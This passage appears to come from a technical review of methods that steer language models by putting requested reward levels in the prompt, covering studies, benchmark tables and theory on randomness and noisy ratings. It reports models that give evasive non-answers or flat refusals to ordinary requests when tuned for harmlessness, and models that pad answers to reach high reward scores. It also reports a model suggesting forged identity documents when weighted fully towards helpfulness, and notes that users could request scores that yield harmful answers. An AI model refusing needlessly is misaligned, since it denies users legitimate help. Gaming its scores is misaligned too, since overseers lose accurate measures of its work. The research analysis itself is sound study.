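The study's sample answers illustrate what the settings do. In one conversation, a user wanted to get a job as a bank teller under a fake identity. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model recommended getting a fake driver's licence, social security card and birth certificate. With equal weights, it described an ordinary job application, with proof of identity and a list of references. With all the weight on harmlessness, it repeatedly answered that it didn't understand the question. In another conversation, a user asked whether a slur for disabled people is acceptable as an insult. The model answered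 with a clear no under equal weights, but only asked for an explanation when all the weight was on harmlessness.

These answers show that RiC can follow preferences, as Yang and colleagues argue. But the evasive answers probably also result from the conversion rule, because putting full weight on harmlessness also means requesting the lowest helpfulness score. The equal-weight answer about the slur seems better on both objectives than the evasive one. Yang and colleagues also warn that malicious users could request scores that lead to harmful answers, and they recommend additional checks and filters.

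For the second task, the model summarised posts from Reddit. Two reward models, trained on different datasets, estimated how much people would like a summary, and a third estimated whether it was faithful to the post. RiC had a large advantage when either preference reward was paired with faithfulness, probably because it started from the original Llama-2, while both PPO methods started from a fine-tuned version. The original model wrote faithful summaries that scored low on preference. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the preference scores but made the summaries less faithful, and the PPO methods had difficulty recovering the lost faithfulness. A version of RLHF that started from the original model would have been a useful comparison, but the study doesn't include one.

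The three-objective test combined harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. Models trained by RLHF on a single reward did well on that reward and poorly on the others. With equal weights, RiC had the most balanced scores of the methods that combined all three. Across 13 preference vectors, its results also came closer to the Pareto front than those of Rewarded Soups. Under the p = ∞ rule, for example, the preference vector (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) gives the first objective the maximum and the other two a level of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is a target of 0.8 on a scale from −4 to 4.

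RiC also worked for images. After fine-tuning on about 120,000 captioned pictures, the image generator Stable Diffusion could trade off the beauty of its pictures against how well they compress. At some settings, it outscored the original generator on both.

### How reliable are these results?

The same reward models labelled the training data, filtered the new responses and graded the final answers. They are small and make many mistakes. On held-out human comparisons, the harmlessness model is 73.7% accurate and the helpfulness model 72.6%, according to Hugging Face's *gpt2 large harmless reward model* page and the corresponding page for the helpfulness model. Part of RiC's high scores may come from features that these models overrate. RLHF and Rewarded Soups optimised the same reward models, so this casts less doubt on the ranking of the methods than on the claim that the answers got better.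 Yang and colleagues did not check the results with human raters. Later work has started to address the problem, and *Which Preferences to Train On?* includes a check with reward models that were not used in training.

The comparison with RLHF also depends on how well the researchers tuned RLHF. Their PPO runs made one pass through the data with a KL penalty weight of 0.2, 200 times the weight that Bai and colleagues used. The two studies' reward scales may differ, so the weights aren't strictly comparable, but a strong penalty could have lowered RLHF's scores. The researchers show their results as curves, without hypervolumes or error bars. In later measurements from *One Model for All* (2026), RiC's hypervolume was slightly above RLHF's for harmlessness and helpfulness (9.257 against 9.047) and slightly below it for humour and helpfulness (6.692 against 6.769).

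The original code also had a flaw. According to *RiC*'s GitHub page, the training examples lacked a marker for the end of the text, so models could fail to stop at the end of an answer. The researchers fixed this in November 2024 and warn that the new version may give different results. They also saw notable differences between models that store their parameters in 8 bits, as in the study, and those that use 16 bits, especially on summaries. RiC's clearest win was on summaries, so that test would be worth repeating with the corrected code and 16-bit parameters.

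### Which parts of the method matter?

Yang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of RiC one at a time. They tested these changes mostly on two pairs of rewards: harmlessness with helpfulness, and one of the preference rewards with faithfulness.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| No online rounds | Still a good range of trade-offs, but a worse front |
| Online rounds without the filter | Most of the benefit of the online rounds remains |
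| No original examples in the online rounds | Little difference |
| Linear rule for the requests | Worse than p = 2 or p = ∞ |
| p = 2 in place of p = ∞ | Very similar results |
| Models with about 1 or 3 billion parameters | The method still works, but larger models generally do better |

The online rounds improve the front mainly by supplying new responses, and the filter adds only a little. This makes sense because the filter lets through more than half of all responses when rewards are independent or conflict. The labels also mark which of the remaining responses are poor, so removing them matters less than it would in training without labels.

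RiC can work without online rounds. The researchers used two rounds for both pairs in these tests, but none for humour and helpfulness, for the other preference reward with faithfulness, or for the three objectives together. In those cases, RiC used only existing responses and still beat the PPO methods. Like Hu and colleagues' result, this suggests that a varied dataset can make up for a lack of exploration.

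The results for p = 2 and p = ∞ were similar, which is the best evidence that the extreme requests are harmless in practice. For equal weights on a scale from −4 to 4, the requested reward on both objectives is about 1.7 with p = 2 and 4 with p = ∞. If (4, 4) were a meaningless input to the model, the results with p = ∞ should have been much worse. However, the similarity also means that the choice of p, the central assumption in the derivation, made little difference. The derivation's practical contribution was to replace the linear rule with one that sets above-average reward requests when a user wants both objectives.

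The researchers also compared RiC with MODPO, a version of DPO for several objectives that trains a separate model for each preference vector. MODPO could trade harmlessness against helpfulness but failed to balance the two summary objectives, and RiC did better on both tasks.

### Training costs

The saving in computation is large. The table gives the GPU hours for harmlessness and helpfulness.

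| Method | Models trained with PPO or RiC | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, one run per preference vector | 5 | 1,477.1 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 622.7 |
| RiC, existing responses only | 1 | 54.0 |
| RiC, one online round | 1 | 103.6 |
| RiC, two online rounds | 1 | 153.2 |

With two online rounds, RiC took about 10% of the time of RLHF and 25% of the time of Rewarded Soups. Most of the saving over RLHF comes from training one model instead of five. A single RLHF run took about 295 hours, so RiC would save about half the time for a developer who wanted only one fixed balance. RLHF would take about 3,250 hours for eleven preference vectors at the same rate, while RiC's time would not change.

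Each online round took about 50 hours, almost as long as the first stage, despite having only a fifth as many training steps. Most of that time presumably went into generating and scoring the 20,000 new responses.

Cheng and colleagues later repeated the comparison on faster GPUs and found a larger gap. RiC took 20.3 hours, Rewarded Soups took 69.5, and RLHF took 726.5 for ten preference vectors. Their own method took 11.3 hours with two online rounds.

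### Rewards that rise together

RiC did poorly when the rewards were positively correlated. Yang and colleagues tried two such pairs, and RiC did not produce a clear front for either. One pair was two reward models trained on very similar data, whose scores had a correlation of 0.60. The other was the length of a summary and the reading level it required, which had a correlation of 0.35. The researchers suspect that the model learned the correlation, followed one score and largely ignored the other.

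Agreement between the reward models explains only part of this. Two reward models that mostly agree leave little to trade off, and Castillo and colleagues' result for Mancelle also implies that the model gains little from using a score it can predict from another. But these correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.35 means that one score accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other.

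The conversion rule probably contributes. It turns a preference vector of (1, 0) into a request for a high first score and a low second score. That combination is common in the data when the rewards conflict, but when they rise together it is rare, such as a long summary in very simple language. Equal weights give the hardest request to satisfy when rewards conflict and the easiest when they rise together. A developer who adds a third or fourth objective is likely to have some pairs of each kind, so using a single rule for all of them will sometimes produce requests for combinations that the model has hardly seen.

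## How well do requested levels of safety and helpfulness shape the answers?

Rewards-in-Context moved scores in the requested direction, but the scores varied much less than the requests did. Other methods that put several scores in the prompt have the same weakness. Asking for more of one attribute often changes another too, which makes it harder to get a particular balance of safety and helpfulness.

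### SteerLM

In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) conditioned a 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on seven attributes: quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness.

1. They trained a model to predict the seven scores of a response, as whole numbers from 0 to 9. It learned from Open Assistant, a set of 48,800 conversations rated by volunteers.
2. They used this model to rescore the Open Assistant responses and to score 348,600 conversations from HH-RLHF, which had no such ratings.
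3. They fine-tuned the base model to write each response given the prompt and a line of scores, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".
4. They sampled new responses with quality set to 9 and the other scores taken from combinations in the data, then scored these responses and fine-tuned the model on them.

The labels accounted for most of the improvement. GPT-4 graded the answers to 80 questions, and the researchers compared each model's total with ChatGPT 3.5's. Fine-tuning without labels reached 79.7% of ChatGPT's total, and adding the volunteers' ratings raised this to 96.2%. Switching to predicted scores added 4.6 points, probably because the prediction model evened out differences between strict and lenient raters. The new responses in step 4 added only 0.5 points, and the final result was 104.2%.

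All these figures come from a single request, with quality and helpfulness at 9 and everything else at 0. Dong and colleagues separately tested how well requests control the answers, using 100 conversation openings that people had written to provoke bad behaviour. They requested four levels of toxicity and measured the result with Perspective, the toxicity classifier that Quark also used.

| Requested toxicity (0 to 9) | Measured toxicity (0 to 1) |
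|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

Higher settings produced more toxic text, but even the highest produced text that was only mildly toxic on average. Perspective may measure something slightly different from what the volunteers rated, so the two scales need not match.

Humour changed more abruptly with the requested setting. When asked for a joke, the model told one at a humour setting of 9, but at 6 or below it said it didn't know any. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it listed activities at low settings. At 6 it added a cheeky remark about brushing your teeth, and at 9 it answered, "By spending it with you, of course!"

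### Better ratings

Open Assistant's ratings didn't separate the qualities that make an answer helpful. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) therefore collected ratings from 0 to 4 for the helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity of 37,120 responses. They used SteerLM to train Llama 2 70B on Open Assistant conversations labelled with these attributes and some of Open Assistant's original attributes.

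The SteerLM model scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions graded by GPT-4. The same base model scored 6.29 when fine-tuned without labels and 7.21 after RLHF on HH-RLHF, which took five times as much computation. Human graders preferred the SteerLM model to the RLHF model 62.9% of the time. Leaving out any one of the five new labels lowered the MT Bench score, and leaving out correctness lowered it the most, to 6.92.

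Raising the requested verbosity increased the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters, but raising the requested complexity moved the reading level only from 8.5 to 9.1 school grades. The reading-level formula may miss part of the change. For example, the model described gravity at low complexity as a force that pulls things together, and at high complexity it also mentioned the curvature of spacetime. Wang and colleagues did not report whether adjusting these two settings changed helpfulness or correctness.

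### SteerLM 2.0

NVIDIA's researchers soon acknowledged that the original method doesn't explicitly make responses match the requested scores. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, proposed a second training stage for this purpose, called SteerLM 2.0. Its goal is P(y | x, a), the ideal distribution that Bayes' rule gives for a response y to a prompt x with requested attributes a. An ordinary fine-tuned model supplies P(y | x), and a reward model supplies P(a | x, y). Because the reward model outputs a single number for each attribute, the researchers spread that number over neighbouring levels to get probabilities. The trained model, Q, should minimise

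loss = KL(P(y | x, a) ‖ Q(y | x, a))

averaged over prompts and requests. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the same loss if responses and labels occur in the data in exactly the ideal proportions. Real data rarely meet this condition. A typical prompt also comes with only one response, so a model can learn to predict the response from the prompt and pay little attention to the label.

SteerLM 2.0 instead compares ten responses to the same prompt and request, all sampled from the original SteerLM model, Q′. Each response yᵢ gets two weights:

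wᵢ = P(a | x, yᵢ) × P(yᵢ | x) / Q′(yᵢ | x, a)

bᵢ = Q(yᵢ | x, a) / Q′(yᵢ | x, a)

After scaling, each set of weights sums to one. The scaled w is the share a response should have among the ten, and the scaled b is the share the current model gives it. Training raises the probability of a response when w exceeds b and lowers it when b exceeds w. At the start, Q and Q′ are identical, so every b is 0.1. If one response fits the request well and has a w of 0.4, training raises its probability with a strength of 0.3. If another has a w of 0.02, training lowers its probability with a strength of 0.08.

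The researchers trained Llama 3 70B this way for two rounds of 20,000 prompts each. Higher scores are better on all three tests in the table.

| Model | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without labels | 7.96 | 32.87 | 39.6 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 31.10 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, one round | 8.24 | 31.10 | 38.8 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 29.93 | 39.1 |

Only the MT Bench score improved, by just 0.11, and the differences on the other two tests are within their margins of error. More importantly, these tests measure the quality of answers for only one set of requested scores, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 and the other two attributes at 2. Wang and colleagues did not compare requested scores with achieved ones, so it remains unknown whether the new loss fixed the intended problem.

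### Separate values for safety and helpfulness

Tuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) did make that comparison in *Towards Safety and Helpfulness Balanced Responses via Controllable Large Language Models*. They wanted one model that could explain in detail to a scientist how to make a potion and give a child a safer answer. They started from the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had already trained to be helpful and safe, and added requested values for safety and helpfulness to the prompt.

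#### Training on the model's own answers

Without collecting new human data, the researchers had the model write several responses to each of its original training prompts. They scored the responses with the two reward models that Meta had used to train the model, then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

They then kept a response only if both scores were extreme, below 0.2 or above 0.8, and kept a prompt only if it had produced more than one kind of extreme response. They rounded the scores to 0.2 or 1 and picked one response at random for each combination of prompt and scores. The training data therefore paired the same prompt with different scores and answers, which made it harder for the model to ignore the scores. This filtering gave the best control of helpfulness with about a quarter of the unfiltered data. But responses that were helpful and unsafe remained rare, because the chat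 model seldom wrote them.

Tuan and colleagues compared three ways to train on these values. One was ordinary fine-tuning. Another, ExMATE, added a penalty for giving the same response a high probability when the values were wrong:

loss = −log P(y | x, right values) + P(y | x, wrong values)

The third was reinforcement learning with PPO, which rewarded the model for hitting the requested scores rather than for scoring high:

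reward = 1 − (achieved helpfulness − requested helpfulness)² − (achieved safety − requested safety)²

#### How much control did it give?

The test used 8,390 prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. The researchers changed one requested value at a time and counted how often the matching score moved in the same direction, which would happen about 50% of the time by chance. They also measured the average gap between requested and achieved scores. For comparison, they tried two methods that involved no training: adding the request to the prompt, and choosing whichever of three responses came closest to the request.

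| Method | Safety moved the right way | Safety gap | Helpfulness moved the right way | Helpfulness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request in the prompt, no training | 48.1% | 0.50 | 49.2% | 0.50 |
| Closest of three responses | 85.9% | 0.48 | 61.7% | 0.47 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.5% | 0.44 | 62.1% | 0.45 |
| ExMATE | 72.7% | 0.43 | 65.1% | 0.44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.9% | 0.33 | 63.9% | 0.45 |

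The untrained model's answers did not depend on the requested levels, so its gap of 0.50 is the baseline for no control. Fine-tuning reduced the gap only slightly. Choosing from three responses usually moved scores in the requested direction but hardly reduced the gap, because the responses mostly had nearly equal scores. Reinforcement learning gave much better control of safety, but not of helpfulness.

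The same reward models labelled the training data and graded the answers. When Tuan and colleagues graded with reward models not used in training, ExMATE moved safety in the right direction 61.6% of the time and helpfulness 60.3%. The correlation between requested and achieved safety fell by more than half, from 0.32 to 0.14, so much of the apparent control probably depended on quirks of the original reward models. Tuan and colleagues conclude instead that their training doesn't overfit those models, because the methods rank similarly under both sets. They didn't report this check for reinforcement learning.

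#### Entanglement

Tuan and colleagues found that safety and helpfulness were entangled as well as subject to a trade-off, meaning that the two scores also tended to rise and fall together. In their training data, the correlation was 0.58 and the rank correlation was 0.70. Fu and colleagues had found negative correlations with a different model and different reward models, so even the sign of the correlation depends on which models write and score the responses.

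In one such response, the model refused a request to hurt the user and recommended a mental health professional or crisis service. The original reward models rated this response extremely safe and helpful, but the independent ones rated it unhelpful.

Entanglement makes it hard for a model to learn what each value means, because one value largely predicts the other. With every method shown except ExMATE, changing the requested safety moved the helpfulness score more reliably than changing the requested helpfulness did. Using eight times as many examples didn't solve this problem. ExMATE's success rate on the researchers' own validation prompts rose from 71.6% to 79.0% for safety, but only from 57.2% to 57.9% for helpfulness.

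Tuan and colleagues suggest two possible causes, the chat model's earlier training for both safety and helpfulness, and reward models trained on entangled human preferences. Starting from the version of Llama 2 without safety training made little difference, which is evidence against the first cause but doesn't rule it out, because that version still learned from responses the chat model wrote.

#### A request that succeeds on paper

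Suppose a user asks which cleaning products should never be mixed, and the training data contain 100 responses. Forty are polite refusals that recommend asking a professional, and the reward models score them high on both safety and helpfulness. Ten explain that bleach and ammonia produce a toxic gas and should be kept apart, and these also score high on both. The other 50 explain how to produce the gas and score high only on helpfulness.

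Refusals and careful explanations both score high on safety and helpfulness, so a request for high values of both matches either kind of answer. By Bayes' rule, an ideal model given this request would refuse 80% of the time. Its scores would equal the targets exactly, yet most users would learn nothing. Requesting low safety would avoid the refusals but bring back the instructions for making the gas. No combination of the two values therefore picks out only the careful explanations.

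Length can cause a similar failure. If raters see longer answers as more useful and more careful, a model can meet a request for high scores by padding its answers. SteerLM's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT 3.5. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers more highly.

One remedy is to give the shared cause its own label, as HelpSteer did with verbosity. The model can then learn to associate length with the verbosity score rather than with helpfulness. A label for refusals might help in the same way. An extra label is less useful when it measures nearly the same thing as another label. In the HelpSteer2 data, helpfulness has a correlation of 0.06 with verbosity and 0.94 with correctness, so a model asked for a very helpful but incorrect answer would have few examples to draw on.

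### Adding preference training

Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, tried to strengthen control by training on pairs of responses as well. Their method, CPO, first fine-tunes a model with requested levels from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, in any combination. It then applies a version of DPO in which the better response of a pair depends on the request. Each response gets a total score

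R = ω₁g₁ + ω₂g₂ + ω₃g₃

where the weights ω sum to one. If the user requested level cᵢ for objective i and the response has level pᵢ, then gᵢ = −λᵢ|pᵢ − cᵢ|, which penalises any departure from the request. If the user made no request for that objective, gᵢ = pᵢ, so more is better.

This handles missing requests better than pure conditioning, which doesn't favour answers that do well on objectives the user leaves out. But a request is no longer a firm requirement. If a user asks for helpfulness 3 and says nothing about honesty, then with equal weights and a λ of 0.5, a response with helpfulness 3 and honesty 4 scores the same as one with helpfulness 5 and honesty 5.

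Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on responses rated by GPT-4, on HH-RLHF, and on a new set of 3,000 harmful requests paired with prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The table gives GPT-4's 1-to-10 ratings of helpfulness on MT Bench.

| Requested helpfulness | Conditional fine-tuning | Followed by ordinary DPO | Followed by CPO's version of DPO |
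|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 6.46 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 6.53 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 6.11 | 6.51 | 5.33 |
| 4 | 6.50 | 6.81 | 6.87 |
| 5 | 6.63 | 6.83 | 6.92 |

Ordinary DPO nearly erased the control gained from fine-tuning, because it raised the quality of answers at every requested level. CPO's version widened the range from about 2 points to more than 5, mostly because the model learned to write much worse answers when asked for low levels. Raising the requested level from 2 to 3 added 3.2 points, while raising it from 4 to 5 added almost nothing.

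CPO scored 1.56 for resistance to harmful prompts at the lowest requested level and 7.64 at the highest, compared with 5.1 and 6.3 after fine-tuning alone. Honesty rose from 5.36 to 8.80, with a dip at level 3.

#### What one request does to the other objectives

Guo and colleagues also set one objective to 5, left the others free and ran all three tests. Curry-DPO, which trains on the objectives one after another, was the strongest method they compared against on the same data. These results differ slightly from those above, even for the same request.

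| Setting | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| CPO, honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| CPO, harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| Curry-DPO, no request | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| CPO, best setting for each test | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

CPO's headline average of 7.69 comes from requesting different levels for each test. With the same levels throughout, its best average only ties with Curry-DPO's. It is reasonable to choose the levels to suit the situation, but somebody first has to recognise which questions are dangerous.

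The drop in helpfulness at harmlessness 5 looks like another case of entanglement. MT Bench consists of ordinary questions about subjects like writing, mathematics and coding, where a harmless answer need not be less helpful. CPO's formula should also have pushed helpfulness up, since the user didn't request a specific level of it. A likely cause is the new safety data, which had ratings for harmlessness but not for helpfulness. A flat refusal could therefore get the top harmlessness rating, and the model may have learned to associate requests for harmlessness 5 with unhelpful answers.

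Requesting high helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together can work better than requesting only some of them. When a user asked how to hide money from the police, the model with helpfulness and honesty set to 5 recommended offshore accounts and shell companies. With harmlessness also set to 5, it warned that hiding money from the police is illegal and suggested legal ways to manage wealth. This is only one example, and the main tests requested one objective at a time.

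### Newer tests of control

In later work, Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Pythia to follow a list of features, each with a level. This version, modelled on SteerLM and used as one of their comparisons with Mancelle, steered less strongly than the version that followed a written instruction. The features were topics rather than qualities such as safety, so the result is better evidence about the format of the request than about the choice of attributes.

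Plain instructions also have side effects. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts to change their reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They expressed the size of each change in words, such as "slightly" or "much", and measured the results with fixed formulas, so errors by a reward model couldn't affect the scores. Each of the 2,048 requests changed three of the four attributes.

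They treated each request as an arrow from the original text's four scores to the desired ones. A rewrite can go too far or not far enough along the arrow, which they call miscalibration. It can also move sideways, which is a side effect, as when a user asks only for a text that is harder to read and the result is also more formal.

Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, typically landed 0.452 from the target, compared with 0.770 for random levels. Larger models were better calibrated, but side effects stayed high. On a scale from 0 (movement straight towards the target) to 1 (movement entirely sideways), the best result was 0.718, about 46 degrees off course. Results were similar for models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

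Better prompts, including instructions to change nothing else, didn't help. Generating up to 128 rewrites and keeping the one closest to the target did help, so the models could produce suitable texts but rarely on the first try. Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to get closer to the target, adjusting only reading difficulty and formality. The trained model did about as well in one attempt as the best of 128, but side effects remained even with just two attributes.

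## When does randomness make the method choose badly, and is text random in that way?

The models described so far rarely delivered exactly the scores users requested. Luck may be one reason. A reward-conditioned model learns which actions came before a given reward, whether or not they caused it. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a choice between two actions. The first earns 100 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise, so its average is 1. The second always earns 10. A model asked for 100 always chooses the first action, because only that action ever earned 100 in its data. More data wouldn't help, since the model has learned the pattern in the data correctly.

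### A limit on the gap

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved how far an ideal model, with unlimited data and perfect training, can fall short of its target:

average target return − average achieved return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

H is the number of steps. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed H. The other two symbols come from the theorem's assumptions.

- Coverage: from every starting situation, at least a fraction α of the training sequences earned exactly the target return.
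- Near-determinism: each action in each situation has one normal result, meaning a next situation and a reward. The chance of any other result is at most ε.
- Consistency: the target falls by each reward as it arrives, as in the Decision Transformer.

The starting situations themselves can be random.

The proof compares the real environment with a simplified one in which the normal result always happens.

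1. In the simplified environment, the ideal model never misses its target. By Bayes' rule, it takes the first action a₁ in situation s₁ with the action's frequency in the data multiplied by P(return = target | s₁, a₁) / P(return = target | s₁). The action leads to a single next situation, s₂, so the top of this fraction equals the probability of earning the rest of the target from s₂. That is also the bottom of the fraction for the second action. The two cancel when the probabilities are multiplied, and the same happens at every later step. What remains at the end is a factor of 1 if the whole sequence of actions earns the target and 0 if it doesn't.
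2. In the real environment, an abnormal result can disturb this cancellation. It changes the top of a fraction by at most ε, which becomes at most ε/α after division by the coverage. Moving to an abnormal next situation adds up to another ε. Over H steps, the model picks a sequence that would miss the target with a probability of at most εH(1/α + 1). A miss costs at most H.
3. A well-chosen sequence can still go wrong when the model carries it out. The chance of an abnormal result somewhere along the way is at most εH, and the cost is again at most H.

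Adding the two losses gives the bound. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, a one-step task can fall short by at most 0.12. For a ten-step task the bound is 12, which is uninformative because the highest possible return is 10. The same small amount of randomness therefore weakens the theorem's guarantee more in longer tasks.

With a well-chosen target, the model also comes within ε(1/α + 3)H² of the best possible return. If ε is zero, it reaches that return, provided the target is the best return achievable from each starting situation and the data contain it.

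### When no target helps

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use three one-step examples to show that the assumptions are necessary. The table shows these examples worked out for ε = 0.1 and a target of 1.

| Actions in the data | What the ideal model does | Average reward | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gamble that pays 1 with a 10% chance is the only action | Gambles | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Half the time a sure 0.9, half the time the same gamble | Always gambles | 0.1 | 0.9 |
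| 10% of the time a good action that pays 1 with a 90% chance, 90% of the time a poor action that pays 1 with a 10% chance | Takes each action half the time | 0.5 | 0.9 |

When the gamble is the only available action, the model makes no mistake, but it still earns 0.9 less than the target. The theorem allows a gap of up to 1.2 here, which is not much larger than the actual gap.

When the alternative to the gamble is a sure reward of 0.9, the model gives up 0.8 by gambling. Lowering the target reward to 0.9 fixes this. The model then picks the sure reward every time, because the gamble never yields exactly 0.9.

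In the last case, no target reward makes the method reliably choose the good action. The only rewards that occur are 0 and 1. The good action is nine times as likely to yield 1, but the poor action is nine times as common in the data, so each accounts for half of the successes, and requesting 1 selects each half the time. Requesting 0 is worse, since it selects the poor action about 99% of the time. Conditioning on 1 still does better than plain imitation, which would average a reward of 0.18, but a method that compared the average reward of each action would average 0.9.

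Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) describe a similar failure in *You Can't Count on Luck*. Their data contain three actions in equal numbers. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third is an even worse gamble. Of the sequences that earned 1, two thirds took the sure reward and one third took the −2.5 gamble and won. A model asked for 1 copies this mixture and earns

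2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

on average. The model never sees the gamble fail among its examples of earning 1.

### Requesting only what the model controls

Paster and colleagues prove that an ideal model can reliably achieve a goal if and only if the environment behaved the same way in the sequences that reached the goal as it does in general. In symbols, for every step,

P(next situation | past) = P(next situation | past, goal reached)

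The gamble breaks this condition because it always wins in the sequences that earned 1 and wins only half the time overall.

Their repair, called ESPER, replaces each sequence's own return with the average return of similar sequences.

1. A network sorts the sequences into clusters. A second network tries to predict what the environment will do next, with the cluster as a clue. The first network learns to make the clue useless for that purpose while keeping it useful for predicting the actions. The clusters then reflect how the agent behaved and not how lucky it was.
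2. Another network estimates the average return in each cluster.
3. The model trains on these averages as its labels, and users request an average.

In the gambling task, each action can form its own cluster. The sure reward gets the label 1 and the −2.5 gamble gets −2.5, so a request for 1 selects only the sure reward.

The researchers compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with conservative Q-learning, which estimates the average return of each action. The other tasks were Connect Four, against an opponent who in a fifth of cases never blocks the rightmost column, and a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048. The highest possible average return was 1 in each.

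| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are the best results after trying different targets. The Connect Four figure for the Decision Transformer is doubtful because, according to the study's text, the method never averaged more than 0.2. Either way, ESPER did better and matched its targets more closely. Users could set its success rate in 2048 anywhere from about 30% to 80%. As the theory predicts, the Decision Transformer did not improve when trained on twenty times as much data, 5 million steps.

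ESPER has to learn how the environment works, and its two competing networks can be hard to train. Yang and colleagues add that it ignores randomness in the rewards themselves. They also point out that very different behaviours can have the same average return, and asking for that average then mixes them.

Their own method, Dichotomy of Control, conditions the model on a learned summary of the future, z, instead of a return. Training enforces two constraints at every step:

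I(reward; z | past, action) = 0

I(next situation; z | past, action) = 0

The summary, z, may contain information about the model's own future actions but none about the environment's random outcomes. Another network, V, predicts the average return for each z. When the model is used, the system samples many values of z and gives the model the one with the highest predicted return. Yang and colleagues prove that V(z) equals the average return the model achieves with z if the constraints hold exactly, training is perfect and the data reflect the environment's true randomness.

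They tested the case in which no target helps, using 1,000 samples and various success rates. Reward conditioning chose between the actions at random, as the formula predicts, and Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible reward. In FrozenLake, where an agent crosses slippery ice, the Decision Transformer and Dichotomy of Control did equally well when the data came from a nearly expert player. With poor data, the Decision Transformer barely beat imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still learned reasonable behaviour. Dichotomy of Control also generally did better on simulated robots with added noise, especially on harder tasks such as the humanoid.

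Both repairs change only what the label measures, so they are relevant to text, where developers can usually choose how to produce the labels.

### One response and a fixed reward model

A language model's action is choosing a token, and its situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, as Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*. Sampling tokens isn't random in the theorem's sense, because the model controls its own choices. If a fixed reward model scores the finished response, the same response to the same prompt always earns the same reward. So ε is zero, and an ideal model has no gap between target and achieved reward.

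The same holds when a user requests several scores at once, such as 2.0 for helpfulness and 1.5 for harmlessness. If the data contain responses to the prompt with exactly these scores, the ideal model produces only those, because by Bayes' rule any response with other scores has a probability of zero.

Luck therefore can't explain the weak control in most of the experiments described earlier. Rewards-in-Context and the safety and helpfulness controls of Tuan and colleagues both scored single responses with fixed reward models, so an ideal model would have hit every target that occurred in the data for the prompt, apart from small rounding errors in the labels. The missed targets must come from imperfect learning or from requests for combinations that the data lacked.

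The result holds only for the reward model that supplied the labels. A response may score high because of that model's quirks, which amount to luck when a different reward model does the scoring. This would explain why Tuan and colleagues measured weaker control with other reward models.

### Noisy ratings

Labels are random again when they come directly from people. Suppose the data contain two answers to a question, A and B, equally often. Raters usually give A a 4, but one time in ten they give it a 5. They usually give B a 1, but three times in ten they give it a 5, perhaps because it is long and confident and some raters don't check it. On average, A gets 4.1 and B gets 2.2.

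A request for 5 selects the answers that received a 5. Of all examples, 5% are A with a 5 and 15% are B with a 5, so the ideal model gives B 75% of the time. The table compares this with other ways to label the same answers.

| Label and request | Share of answer A | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 50% | 3.15 |
| One person's rating, request 5 | 25% | 2.68 |
| "Good" for a rating of 4 or more, request "good" | 77% | 3.66 |
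| Average rating, request 4.1 | 100% | 4.10 |

Asking for the top rating makes the answers worse than not asking for any rating. Asking for a 4 would have worked perfectly, because B never gets a 4, but a developer can't count on real ratings having such a gap.

A label with only two levels is safer. Let p be the chance that a response gets the good label, and let E stand for the average over the training data. Ordinary imitation produces good labels at a rate of E[p]. Conditioning on the good label multiplies each response's probability by p and rescales, so the rate becomes

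E[p²] / E[p]

This is never lower than E[p], because E[p²] − E[p]² is the variance of p, which can't be negative. Two-level labels like those of Korbak and colleagues therefore can't backfire in this way, though they may fall well short of the best response. Fine scales offer more control but can attach the top label to responses that are mostly bad.

Requesting several noisy scores at once makes the problem worse. If raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness independently, and the chances above apply to each score, answer A gets two 5s 1% of the time and answer B gets them 9% of the time. A request for two 5s therefore selects B 90% of the time.

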